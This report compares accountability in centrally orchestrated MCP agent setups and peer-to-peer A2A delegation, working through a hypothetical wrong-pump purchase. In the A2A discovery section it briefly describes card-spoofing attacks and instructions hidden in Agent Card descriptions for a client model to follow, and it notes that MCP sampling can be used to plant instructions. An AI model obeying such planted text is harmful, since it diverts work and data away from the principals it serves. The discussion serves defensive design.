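# Accountability in peer-to-peer AI agent systems and in centrally orchestrated ones

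## Agents, delegation and what accountability requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps and acts through other software. For example, an agent with access to a booking system and a bank card can buy a plane ticket instead of just describing the flights, as a chatbot would. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and place orders, and some agents hand parts of their work to other agents, including ones that belong to other companies. When this causes a loss, whoever bears it will want to know what happened and who must answer for it. A common claim is that both are harder to establish when agents pass work among themselves than when one central program takes every step. This claim is hard to test without defining "agent" and "accountability", which each have several meanings.

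*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of multi-agent systems, describes an agent as running in a loop. The model receives a context made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. It then proposes an action as a tool call, a structured request to outside software that names an operation (such as transferring funds) and supplies the details (such as the amount and the account). An ordinary program, rather than the model, sends the request to a database, web service or payment system and adds the result to the context. The model then proposes the next action. The order of the calls emerges as the agent runs, rather than being fixed in advance by a programmer, and depends on a context that may include web pages and messages from strangers.

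The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for four properties rather than choosing a definition: working with little supervision, pursuing complex goals, acting directly on an environment and coping with varied tasks. In practice, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, finds that legal definitions regularly confuse what a model can do with the architecture of the system around it. The architecture matters for accountability because it determines which program sends each request and who can see it.

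### One host or a chain of peers

An agent delegates when it gives another agent a task to carry out. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this is more than splitting up a job, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility. Looking up the price of a numbered part in a catalogue involves little discretion, but an agent asked to find a suitable part at a good price has to choose where to look, what counts as suitable and perhaps whether to pass the job on. An agent's user may therefore be another agent, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular agent or tool server.

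In centralised tool orchestration, one application, the host, runs the model, holds the conversation, makes every tool call and receives every result. In peer-to-peer delegation, agents choose other agents at run time and hand them tasks directly, and no host has access to every exchange. The task moves along a delegation chain from the first request to the final action. An agent in the chain may be opaque, meaning that its model, tools, memory and plans are hidden from the agent that delegated to it.

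Many real systems fall between these two. IMDA describes a "supervisor" pattern, in which one agent coordinates specialised agents, and a "swarm", in which agents work at the same time and hand off to one another as needed. A supervisor looks like a host but may see much less. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the orchestrating agent has nominal authority over its sub-agents but can see only part of their reasoning.

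Centrally orchestrated systems have wider technical support so far than peer-to-peer ones. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they studied supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, while 6, all business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. These counts describe public documentation at the end of 2025, and a product that supports a protocol may rarely use it. Regulators have nonetheless started to address the less common design. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated its framework in May 2026 with practices and case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

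### The pump

In a hypothetical case, a pump fails at a manufacturing firm, and the maintenance manager instructs the firm's AI purchasing agent to replace it for under 5,000 euros. The part that arrives some days later is within budget, but it is the wrong one, and the terms of sale rule out a refund.

In version A, one host at the firm runs the purchasing agent. The host calls a search tool to find sellers, a catalogue tool to compare specifications and a payment tool to place the order. Each tool returns its result to the host.

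In version B, the purchasing agent delegates the task to a sourcing agent operated by a second company. The sourcing agent delegates to a broker agent operated by a third company, and the broker agent orders the part. The purchasing agent receives a confirmation, but it does not receive the messages between the other two agents and cannot see how either of them chose.

Versions A and B differ in more than the shape of the network. Version B also has three owners instead of one firm in charge, and its agents are opaque. Delegation between peers does not require either feature. The firm could run all three agents itself, let them delegate to one another directly and keep a copy of every message. Version A may also involve outsiders, because the catalogue tool may belong to another company, which may refuse to say how it matched the part to the pump. So if accountability is harder to establish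 in version B, delegation between peers may not be the reason.

### Actor, forum and consequences

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability in research on non-governmental organisations alone. AI researchers often borrow a definition from public administration, which Mark Bovens (2007) set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to show whether a given official was accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify what it did. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

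Suppose the firm's finance director calls in the maintenance manager about the useless part. The manager has to explain why she gave the agent that instruction and why nobody checked the order before it went out. The director can question her further, accept or reject her explanation, and take away her authority to buy. This case has all of Bovens's elements, and it would still have them if the director listened and then did nothing, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish may still be very good at getting people redress. A firm whose production line has stopped may also care more about getting a working pump than about punishing anyone, and Cranefield and Oren list several kinds of remedy, including correction of the error, compensation and a guarantee against repetition.

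The definition also excludes things that are often mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes its agents' logs is transparent, but Bovens points out that transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The 5,000-euro ceiling is a form of control because it directs conduct beforehand. Accountability comes afterwards, although people who expect to be questioned later may well behave differently now.

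Bovens's account of delegation is relevant to version B. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and accountability runs back up the same chain. Each middle link is a forum for the link below and an actor before the link above, so nobody at the top has to watch everything. By analogy, the firm could hold the second company to account for the wrong part without ever learning that a broker existed, and the second company could then turn to the third. This is a reason to doubt that accountability needs a single party that can see every exchange. However, it depends on an obligation at each link. Civil servants' offices come with such obligations, but two agents that found each other a second before the order may have no agreement that creates one.

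From here on, this report treats a person or an organisation as the actor that must answer, although an agent's explanation can be part of the account that actor gives. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition to AI and concludes that too many current systems fail it, because people cannot question them, discuss their decisions with them or sanction them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that a scientist who supervises a computing job knows a bad decision can affect her own future, while an AI system has no such stake in how people respond to its decisions. Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful. In their fictional earthquake scenario, a human operator questions a delivery robot about a delay, learns that a rule kept it from requesting a fresh map, and changes the rule for all the robots. The robot's answers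 help the operator understand and fix the problem, but the robot loses nothing if the operator judges it badly, and it cannot compensate the injured people who waited for supplies.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Arguments about AI agents often slide between accountability and ideas close to it. A few small cases, most of them invented, keep them apart.

Someone can be accountable for a loss without having caused it, deserving moral blame for it or owing damages. For example, if an official loses a family's file, the minister may answer for it in parliament and resign, even though she has never met the official, reviewed nothing and, with the file gone, has no record to check. Bovens calls this general strategy hierarchical, in which the person at the top takes the blame before outsiders and deals with subordinates internally.

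A system is auditable when a third party can use its records to reconstruct and check each action and the authority for it. For example, suppose a hobbyist's program measures the temperature of an empty field every hour and publishes a signed log together with the instruction it follows. Any stranger can verify the log, so the program is auditable even though there is no harm, wrong or legal claim, no person examines the readings, and nobody has to justify them to anyone.

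Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by construction, since they define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. The claim is too strong on Bovens's definition because, as the example of the minister shows, a forum can hold someone to account even when the records are missing. But the forum then can't check the explanation, and has less assurance that the right party faces the consequences. Their claim is best read as one about well-founded judgements, and as such it is persuasive.

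Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Cranefield and Oren repeat the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's example of two people who meet and marry because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them on a bus. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody recorded or reviewed the choice of seat, nobody can blame or sue the passenger for it, and no forum will ask about it.

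Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Suppose a man tells a spiteful lie about a colleague over the phone without realizing the line has gone dead. He deserves blame for trying, even though the lie reaches no one and so causes nothing, breaks no law and leaves no trace, and no one is there to stop him or demand an explanation.

Liability is a legal duty to bear a cost or a penalty. Imagine a statute under which a boat's registered owner must pay to remove it from a shipping channel, regardless of what set it adrift. One night, a storm breaks a sound mooring and the boat drifts into the channel. The owner is liable even though they neither caused the drift nor did anything wrong, no one was there to intervene, and no record shows how the rope broke. The insurer pays the bill without asking any questions, so the owner never gives an account of what happened.

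In human review, a person examines a proposed or completed action and has the power to change, stop or reverse it. Suppose a volunteer reads the draft notice for a village fête and may hold it back, but rain cancels the fête before she decides. She has reviewed the notice, even though she has kept no note, owes no one an explanation, and nothing has happened for which anyone could be blamed or held liable.

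### Gaps, and four questions about them

An accountability gap exists when an action affects someone and nobody can in practice make any identifiable party answer for it. Bovens uses "accountability deficit" for a lack of accountability arrangements, but a gap can open even where the arrangements look complete on paper, for example if the company named in a contract no longer exists. Popular use is looser. In TechRadar's *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, an opinion piece by the managing director of Estonia's e-Residency programme, the gap includes questions of authorisation and the limits of an agent's authority as well as responsibility for errors. Four questions separate these issues, and the pump example helps illustrate each one.

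- What happened? An investigator needs a trace, the linked record of the steps in carrying out one request, to find where the right pump turned into the wrong part.
- Who authorised it? The manager approved a replacement under 5,000 euros. Whether that covered a purchase without a right of return, or an order by a company she had never heard of, is another matter.
- Who answers for it? Some person or organisation has to explain the purchase to the firm and face the possibility of making it good.
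- Who could have stopped it? Someone may have had the knowledge, the time and the power to halt the order before it became final.

Philosophers classify the problem differently. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites a well-known scheme by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, which divides the "responsibility gap", the supposed absence of anyone responsible for what an autonomous machine does, into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The four questions are easier to apply to a particular design because they cover what an injured party would have to find out. Nian and colleagues start from a similar list (what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible) but leave out the chance to intervene, which affects whether any judgement is fair. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* borrows the term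 "moral crumple zone" for the position of human operators who absorb liability for failures they could not have prevented. The chance to intervene matters even more when an action is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks, and a non-refundable order is close to irreversible.

Answering one question does not answer the others. Under the Estonian proposal that TechRadar's contributor describes, a natural person would be liable for the operations of an agent linked to that person's registered identifier. Such a rule would establish who pays for the part, but not how the mistake arose or whether that person could have caught it. In version B, the second company might refund the firm at once under its contract without any of the three companies ever discovering which agent misread the order. In version A, the cause can be known while nobody accepts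 responsibility. The host's log records every call and shows that the catalogue tool returned the wrong part number, but the catalogue's operator points to terms of use that exclude all liability. The manager says that the IT department chose the agent, the IT department says that the manager set the task, and the firm has never decided which of them must explain a bad purchase.

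## How a central host handles tool calls

The standard that connects the host in version A to its tools partly determines what the host can record and refuse. For many agents that standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose maintainers released a new specification on 28 July 2026. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main software kits that implement MCP get close to half a billion downloads a month, although a single developer may account for many downloads.

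### Host, client and server

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host reaches tools through clients and servers. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the firm's own machine or belong to another company. A client is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with exactly one server. According to MCP's *Architecture* page, the host creates a separate client for each server, so the firm's host in version A has one client each for search, the catalogue and payment. When the specification places a duty on the client, the host's developer has to implement it.

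The one-to-one link keeps the servers apart. Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The search server receives search terms, and the payment server receives an order. The host keeps the full history and controls what passes from one server to another.

This protects the firm's privacy, but it also prevents the payment server from catching the mistake with the pump. That server receives a part number and a price, but not the manager's instruction or the broken pump's specifications. The catalogue server has the specifications but is not told whether anyone bought the part. Only the host has all of this information, so it has to do any check on the whole purchase.

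### One payment, step by step

Before the host can use the payment server, its client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The server can also attach annotations about a tool's behavior. A careless or dishonest operator could describe a tool wrongly, so the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

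Suppose the model now has a part number from the catalogue and proposes a call to a tool named "place_order", with the seller, the part number, a quantity of one and a price of 4,650 euros. Nothing has left the host yet, so the host can still discard the proposal without any effect on the outside world. It can also store the proposal with everything in the model's context at that moment, including the manager's instruction and the catalogue result. However, its only record of the model's reasons is whatever explanation the model has written.

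An ordinary program in the host can then check the proposal against the firm's rules. The price is below the 5,000-euro ceiling, so the order passes. A rule against buying parts without a right of return would be useful here, but the program couldn't apply it because neither the call nor the earlier results include the terms of sale. The host can then show the manager the tool and its inputs and wait for her decision. She can refuse, and the host can record what it showed her, what she chose and when. The record will not show whether she compared the part number with the pump, and someone who sees dozens of such prompts a day may approve them without reading.

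Once she approves, the client sends the call. The message contains an identifying number (say 41), the tool's name, its inputs, the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports. MCP is stateless, which the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines as every request containing all the information the server needs to process it. The host can therefore keep an exact and complete copy of what it sent. After sending the call, the host can no longer prevent the order by itself. It can try to cancel the order, but whether that works depends on how far the payment server has got in processing it.

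If the connection breaks at this point, the client loses the reply and must send the call again under a new number, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page. This is a particular problem for payments, because the payment server may have placed the order before the connection broke. The host's log would then contain two requests and one result, and the firm would need the payment server's or the seller's records to find out whether it had bought one pump or two.

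If the connection holds, the payment server may still need input before it can finish. Suppose its developers built it to confirm that buyers know when a sale is final. It replies to call 41 with a result marked "input_required" and a yes-or-no question about the missing right of return. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) rules, that reply ends call 41. The client shows the manager the question and, if she agrees, sends the original call again as number 42 with her answer attached. The host can also refuse by never sending call 42, since servers must not assume that a client will retry. This exchange could be the most useful log entry in the dispute over the pump, because it would show that the manager knew she could not get a refund. The server may also attach a block of its own data, which the client must return unchanged without inspecting it. The host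 can store that block but may be unable to interpret it.

The host sees less of the payment itself. In MCP, a server's request for information from the user is called elicitation, and the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page bars servers from collecting payment credentials through a form in the host. The payment server therefore answers call 42 with a web address. The host must show the manager the full address, get her consent and open the page so that neither the host nor the model can read it. She enters the card details there. The host can record that she agreed to open the page, but it receives neither the details nor any direct notice that she finished. It sends the call a third time, as number 43, and the server either completes the order or requests input again. This arrangement sensibly keeps card numbers out of the model's context and the host's logs, but it also leaves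 the host without a direct record of the payment.

Call 43 returns an order number and a result marked "complete". The host can store the result, check its format against the schema and pass it to the model. The format check will not reveal the mistake, because a confirmation for the wrong pump can still match the schema. The host could also withhold the result from the model, but the firm would still have bought the part.

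If the order had failed, for example because the price had risen, the server could have returned an error. The specification recommends giving such errors to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again. The model might then try a higher price or a different part. A host that asks for consent to every call would show the manager the change, but a host that asks once per task would send the altered order without showing her the change.

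### What the protocol requires and what it can enforce

In this example, the way the firm had set up its host determined what the manager and the firm's rules could stop. Some of the specification's main safeguards are absolute requirements, marked MUST, while others are recommendations, marked SHOULD, which a developer may set aside for good reason.

| Safeguard | Force in the specification |
|---|---|
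| A person can deny a tool call | SHOULD |
| The host shows the user the inputs before it sends a call | SHOULD |
| The host asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| The host logs tool use for audit | SHOULD |
| The host shows which server is requesting information from the user | MUST |
| The user can decline a server's request for information | MUST |
| The server validates inputs and controls access to its tools | MUST |

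The rules are thus stricter about a server's questions to the manager than about the purchase itself. The introduction to the Model Context Protocol specification makes a broader statement, that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it writes "must" in lower case and gives the word its special force only in capitals. It also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

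The required fields in a tool call cover the protocol version and the client's features, but not whether a person approved the action. A call that a manager studied for ten minutes can be identical to one that a host sent with all its approval prompts turned off. The server must reject a request that lacks the protocol version, but it has no comparable way to detect missing consent. When a breach leaves no sign in the messages, even rules marked MUST depend on developers to follow them.

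The firm therefore can't prove that anyone oversaw the purchase just by showing that its agent uses MCP. It would need to produce the host's settings, rules and log. Accountability is still possible, because the finance director can ask whoever wrote the host, and whoever configured it at the firm, why it placed orders without confirmation. The protocol gives the firm a convenient place to add a check, but the firm has to decide whether to add one.

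### What changed in July 2026

Under the previous specification, from November 2025, a client using MCP over the web first exchanged versions and capabilities with the server. The server could then issue a session identifier for the client to include in every later request. The 2026 revision removed both steps, so an investigator can now interpret a stored request without finding the opening exchange. A server that needs to connect several calls, for example to track a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model supplies as an ordinary input in the next call. The host can therefore see that two calls concern the same basket, although the contents remain on the server. However, the host no longer receives a session identifier it can use to group calls, so its developers have to supply their own.

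Removing sessions also prevents attackers from stealing them. Akamai, which sells network security, credits the revision with ending this kind of hijacking but warns that it leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. This changes less for consent, which the protocol could not enforce before the revision either.

The revision also makes it easier to put a check outside the host. Web requests must now name the operation and the tool in their headers, the labels that network equipment reads before the body of a message. The firm could run a gateway that blocks "place_order" for every agent on its network, including agents whose hosts have no prompts. A server's developers can also mark an input to be copied into the headers. If they marked a price in whole euros, the gateway could also enforce the 5,000-euro ceiling.

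Servers' questions to users are now easier to trace to the calls that caused them. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, the near-final version of May 2026, a server may request something only while it is processing a client's request, which earlier versions merely recommended. The final rules on message patterns, in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), are stricter and forbid servers to initiate requests at all. A question therefore reaches the manager only inside the reply to a call, and the host can store each question with the call that led to it. However, the revision also removed the notice that a server could send when a user finished an interaction on an outside web page. The host now has to repeat the original call to find out whether the user has finished, which is why the payment for the pump needed call 43.

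Three new standard fields, "traceparent", "tracestate" and "baggage", help investigators match records from different systems. The host can generate an identifier for the manager's request and attach it to every call. If the catalogue server records the identifier and passes it to the services it uses, an investigator with access to all their records can assemble the steps into one tree. The release-candidate post describes this as following a call through the server to "whatever the server calls downstream", which is possible only if each operator cooperates. The fields are optional, and the Model Context Protocol proposal behind them standardized the names and formats for a practice that some developers had already adopted. The fields give the host a common reference number for the catalogue's work but no access to the catalogue's records, so it matters after a loss who holds them.

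The revision also reduces what a host may receive by deprecating sampling, a feature that lets a server use the host's model. The catalogue server could use sampling to send the host a prompt with the pump's specifications and two candidate parts, and receive the model's choice. The Model Context Protocol (2026) page on sampling recommends that users be able to read and edit such prompts, review the answers and refuse the request. The firm might discover through such a review that the server had sent the wrong specifications. Developers of new servers should instead connect directly to a company that provides models, and the host then receives only the part number. The Model Context Protocol guide to client features says that the protocol defines no replacement for sampling.

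Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argues that the change improves security overall. Sampling lets a server put text into the host's model, which an attacker could use to plant instructions or extract private data. It is also complicated to build, partly because it needs human approval. Few clients have ever supported it, so the loss to oversight is small at present. That loss could grow as more servers run their own models, because hosts will have no standard way to see what those models receive.

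The other deprecated feature is protocol logging, which lets a server send messages about its work to the host. Van Gent considers established logging tools better suited to this. A server on the firm's own machine can write to its standard error stream, a text output that the host can capture. For other servers, the recommended route is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting operational records from software. The server's operator decides where those records go, so the host loses its built-in channel for logs from remote servers, though that channel only ever carried what the server's developers chose to report. Both deprecated features remain in the protocol for now, and the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) page sets their earliest removal at the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

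### Where the host's view ends

The host has a complete copy of what it sends to a server and what it receives back, but no record of what the server does in between. After the catalogue server receives the pump's specifications, it may search a database, run its own model or pass the question to another company's agent, which may delegate it again. To the host, all of these look like one tool call. The separation between servers also applies only to traffic that goes through the host. If the same company runs the catalogue server and the payment server, nothing in MCP stops it from connecting the two outside the host.

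A server can also gain powers that the host does not supervise. Suppose the payment server needs access to the firm's account with a parts seller. It can send the manager to a web page where she grants that access, then store the credentials for later calls. The specification forbids the server from sharing those credentials with the client, so that a compromised host can't leak them. The host therefore records each call it makes to the payment server, but not what that server does in the seller's system with the manager's permission.

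If the firm investigates why the wrong part was chosen, the host's log may show that the catalogue server received the right specifications and returned the wrong part number. The log will not show whether the catalogue's database was out of date, its model misread the specifications, or another agent supplied the answer. To find out, the firm needs the cooperation of the catalogue's operator or a legal right to the operator's records.

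## How peer agents find and delegate to one another

If the catalogue's operator in version A passes the question to another company's agent, the two agents need a common way to assign the work and return a result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this, and the agents in version B could use it at every handover. Google published it in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the first stable version to 12 March 2026. In August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) calls A2A infrastructure for "horizontal, peer-to-peer collaboration". That description fits version B, but developers also use A2A in systems with a single coordinator.

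### Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts

A2A standardises four kinds of object. An Agent Card is a file in which an operator describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A message is one turn of communication and can carry text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state. An artifact is something the task produced, such as an order confirmation. The agent that sends a request is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server or remote agent.

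The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to give the agent's name, description, version and skills, but the name of the organisation behind the agent is optional. A valid card can therefore leave the firm with no one to contact about a wrong pump, unless the firm has told its purchasing agent to ignore cards that name no organisation.

The remote agent creates each task and chooses its identifier. It may instead answer a simple request with a single message, which leaves the client no task to look up later. For longer work, the specification recommends putting results in artifacts rather than messages, partly because messages may not be kept. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some of them. The sourcing agent might write halfway through the job that the exact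 model is out of stock and that it is looking at a near equivalent. That message could be the most important evidence in the dispute, but the firm can count on having it only if the purchasing agent received it and saved a copy.

While a task runs, the client follows it through its state. Version 1.0 defines nine.

| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | Yes |
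| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | Yes |
| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | Yes, once it has the information |
| Authorisation required | The remote agent needs a credential or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| Completed | The remote agent reports success | No |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | No |
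| Rejected | The remote agent declined the task | No |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown (a placeholder that the data format needs) | Not applicable |

The remote agent itself sets these states to track progress. In version B the task ends as "completed", because the sourcing agent was asked for a pump and has a confirmation for one. The purchasing agent can request cancellation while the task is running, but the specification does not guarantee that the request will succeed. If an agent further down the chain needs an approval, each agent above it can pass the request up to its own client.

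### Finding a partner

An operator can publish its agent's card at a fixed path on its website. Any client that has the site's address can then fetch the card without prior arrangement. A client can also get cards from a catalogue, or its developers can enter them by hand.

A client can use the fixed address only if it already knows which company it wants. Otherwise it needs a catalogue, and A2A has no standard one, according to part 2 of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The protocol also does not define what a skill means. A skill consists of a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few sample requests, so a language model or the developer's own rules must match the task to an agent. If two cards both offer "industrial parts sourcing", the purchasing agent's model may choose between them based on how each operator describes itself.

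Attackers can also use cards to deceive clients. Ghumare describes two such attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker's agent. In the other, the attacker hides instructions in a card's descriptions, hoping the client's model will follow them.

Digital signatures let clients detect tampering with the address. The operator puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same sequence of characters, and signs that sequence with a private key. The client rebuilds the standard form from the card it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the address has changed since the card was signed. However, signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients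 verify a signature before they trust a card.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Signed cards verify identity only if the client has the right key. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key and include a link to that key, and the signature will match. The client therefore needs a list of keys it already associates with particular companies, or some other way to connect the key to its owner.

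Even then, a valid signature shows only that the owner of the key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The owner may be incompetent or close to bankruptcy, and hidden instructions pass the check if the owner wrote them. Ghumare rightly treats the decision to delegate as separate from the check. In version B, the firm would still have the wrong pump even if the second company's signature were valid. The signature would, however, make it harder for the second company to deny afterwards that it had advertised the skill.

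### Why the remote agent stays closed

One of the specification's guiding principles is "opaque execution". Agents work together using the skills they declare and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their plans or how their tools work. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as a way to protect private data and intellectual property. The broker's list of sellers and the discounts it has negotiated may be most of what the third company has to sell, and the company would probably not join a network that required it to show them to every client.

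Opacity also lets vendors work independently. Rao Surapaneni, a vice-president at Google Cloud, told Axios that A2A began from the hypothesis that customers use agents from several providers (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). If the purchasing agent relied on the sourcing agent's internal steps, the company running the sourcing agent would break its customers' systems whenever it changed its model or database. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) argue that the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* had already set the aim of letting agents collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context.

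In the pump example, opacity means that the purchasing agent doesn't learn which sellers the sourcing agent considered, what its standing instructions are (such as to prefer sellers that pay a commission) or whether a person looked at the order. The purchasing agent also doesn't learn that a broker exists. The standard task description has no field for subcontractors, only a general-purpose space for extra data.

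A2A does not require the sourcing agent to name the broker, but the agent could do so in a message, and the firm could refuse to deal with any company whose agent won't. The firm would then depend on the second company to report truthfully, because the protocol gives a client no way to check what a remote agent reports about its own work.

A tool can be as closed as an agent, as the catalogue server in version A is, but an agent usually decides more. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes tools as generally predictable, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and agents as systems that plan, hold long conversations and may behave less predictably. A catalogue lookup that returns the wrong number is a fault in one step, whereas the sourcing agent in version B decides what counts as a replacement, where to look for it and whether to delegate the job.

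### The order, hop by hop

Suppose the manager gives the purchasing agent the failed pump's model number and inlet size, 40 millimetres, and tells it to spend less than 5,000 euros. The purchasing agent reads several cards, picks the sourcing agent and sends it a message with all three details. The sourcing agent creates a task, returns its identifier and reports that it is working.

The sourcing agent becomes a client itself. It reads the broker's card and writes a new message, asking for "this model or an equivalent" under 5,000 euros and leaving out the inlet size. The broker creates a second task with its own identifier. A2A does not oblige either company to tell the firm about the second task, and the purchasing agent still has a single task in the state "working".

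The broker finds an equivalent pump with a 50-millimetre inlet and orders it from a seller, perhaps through an MCP tool. The seller's confirmation includes the inlet size and a no-returns condition. The broker passes on an artifact with the order number, the price and the delivery date. The sourcing agent copies these three facts into its own artifact and marks its task as completed. The purchasing agent then tells the manager that a pump is on its way.

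| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | The manager's instruction, the sourcing agent's card, the first task and its artifact | The request to the broker, the seller's terms, any sign of a third company |
| Second company | The purchasing agent's request, the broker's card, both tasks and their artifacts | The seller's confirmation, the broker's reasons |
| Third company | The sourcing agent's request, the seller's listing and confirmation | The inlet size, the manager's instruction |
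| Seller | The broker's order | The purpose of the order |

Each message looks reasonable by itself. The mistake is visible only to someone who has both the manager's instruction and the seller's listing, and no party in the chain has both. In version A, the host could at least have compared the instruction with whatever the catalogue returned before placing the order.

### A star and a graph that grows

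In the drawing below, each arrow runs from the party that assigns work to the party that receives it.

```
Version A                      Version B

       search                  purchasing agent (the firm)
         ^                            |
         |                            v
       host ---> catalogue     sourcing agent (second company)
         |                            |
         v                            v
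      payment                  broker agent (third company)
                                      |
                                      v
                                    seller
```

Version A is a star in which the host has one exchange with each of *n* tools, so its records can cover all *n* exchanges. In a line of *n* handovers, the first party takes part in one exchange and each middle party in two, so the smallest group whose records can cover every exchange has *n*/2 members, rounded up.

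Version B has three handovers, and covering them all takes records from at least two parties. The firm's own records and the third company's would be enough, so the firm would most need help from the third company, which it had never heard of. The second company's records are easier to ask for because the firm has dealt with that company, but combined with the firm's own they leave out the order to the seller.

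Version B forms a line, but peer delegation can produce any directed graph (a set of points with arrows between them). The sourcing agent might ask four brokers for quotes, and one broker might send a question back to another agent at the firm. The graph takes shape only as the work proceeds. Before the manager gave her instruction, nobody could have drawn the arrow from the sourcing agent to the broker, because the sourcing agent had not yet chosen one.

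In every A2A exchange, a client requests work and a server does it, so the two sides are not equals within that exchange. They are peers in the sense that the same agent can take either role. The sourcing agent, for example, acts as a server to the firm and then as a client of the broker.

### Shape, ownership and timing

Version B differs from version A in the shape of the network, the number of operators and when the partners meet. Each of these can change without the others, though people who compare the two designs often treat them as one difference.

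The shape determines which party can record or refuse an exchange. If the firm ran all three agents of version B itself, the shape would stay the same, with no single program handling every message, but the firm could collect the records from its own staff.

The number of operators determines whose permission an investigator needs. Microsoft (2026) notes in a developer article on A2A version 1.0 that a company can open an internal agent to outside partners without rewriting it. The messages and the arrows in a diagram of the system can stay the same, and the code might too, but another company may then hold some of the logs. An investigator would have to ask that company for them.

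The timing of discovery determines whether anyone can check a partner, or make an agreement with it, before work begins. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, distinguishes discovery before a task, for example from a local file, from discovery during one. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* describes direct configuration as effective for known, stable relationships but less flexible when a client needs new partners. The three companies in version B could settle the whole chain in advance and sign contracts that oblige each of them to keep records and explain mistakes. This would add the obligation at each link that Bovens's account of delegation depends on, without changing the chain's shape or owners. A central host can also pick an unfamiliar tool from a catalogue at run time, which brings an unknown party into the firm's star-shaped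 system.

Opacity is also a separate matter, because it is a property of an individual agent rather than of the network. It often accompanies divided ownership, since companies keep secrets from one another. But an outside supplier may agree to disclose how its agent works, and a department may refuse to disclose this even to others in the same company.

### Systems that fit neither picture

The catalogue tool in version A might have an agent behind it. Jones and Blount accept that developers may offer an A2A agent's skill as an MCP tool if the skill is simple to call. They argue that the boundary between the protocols depends on the interaction, not on the code behind it. That rule is sensible for a developer choosing a protocol, but it does not help the firm much after a loss, because the host's records would show a star with three tools either way. The number of operators matters most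 in this case, because the firm must ask someone else for the hidden agent's logs unless it runs that agent itself.

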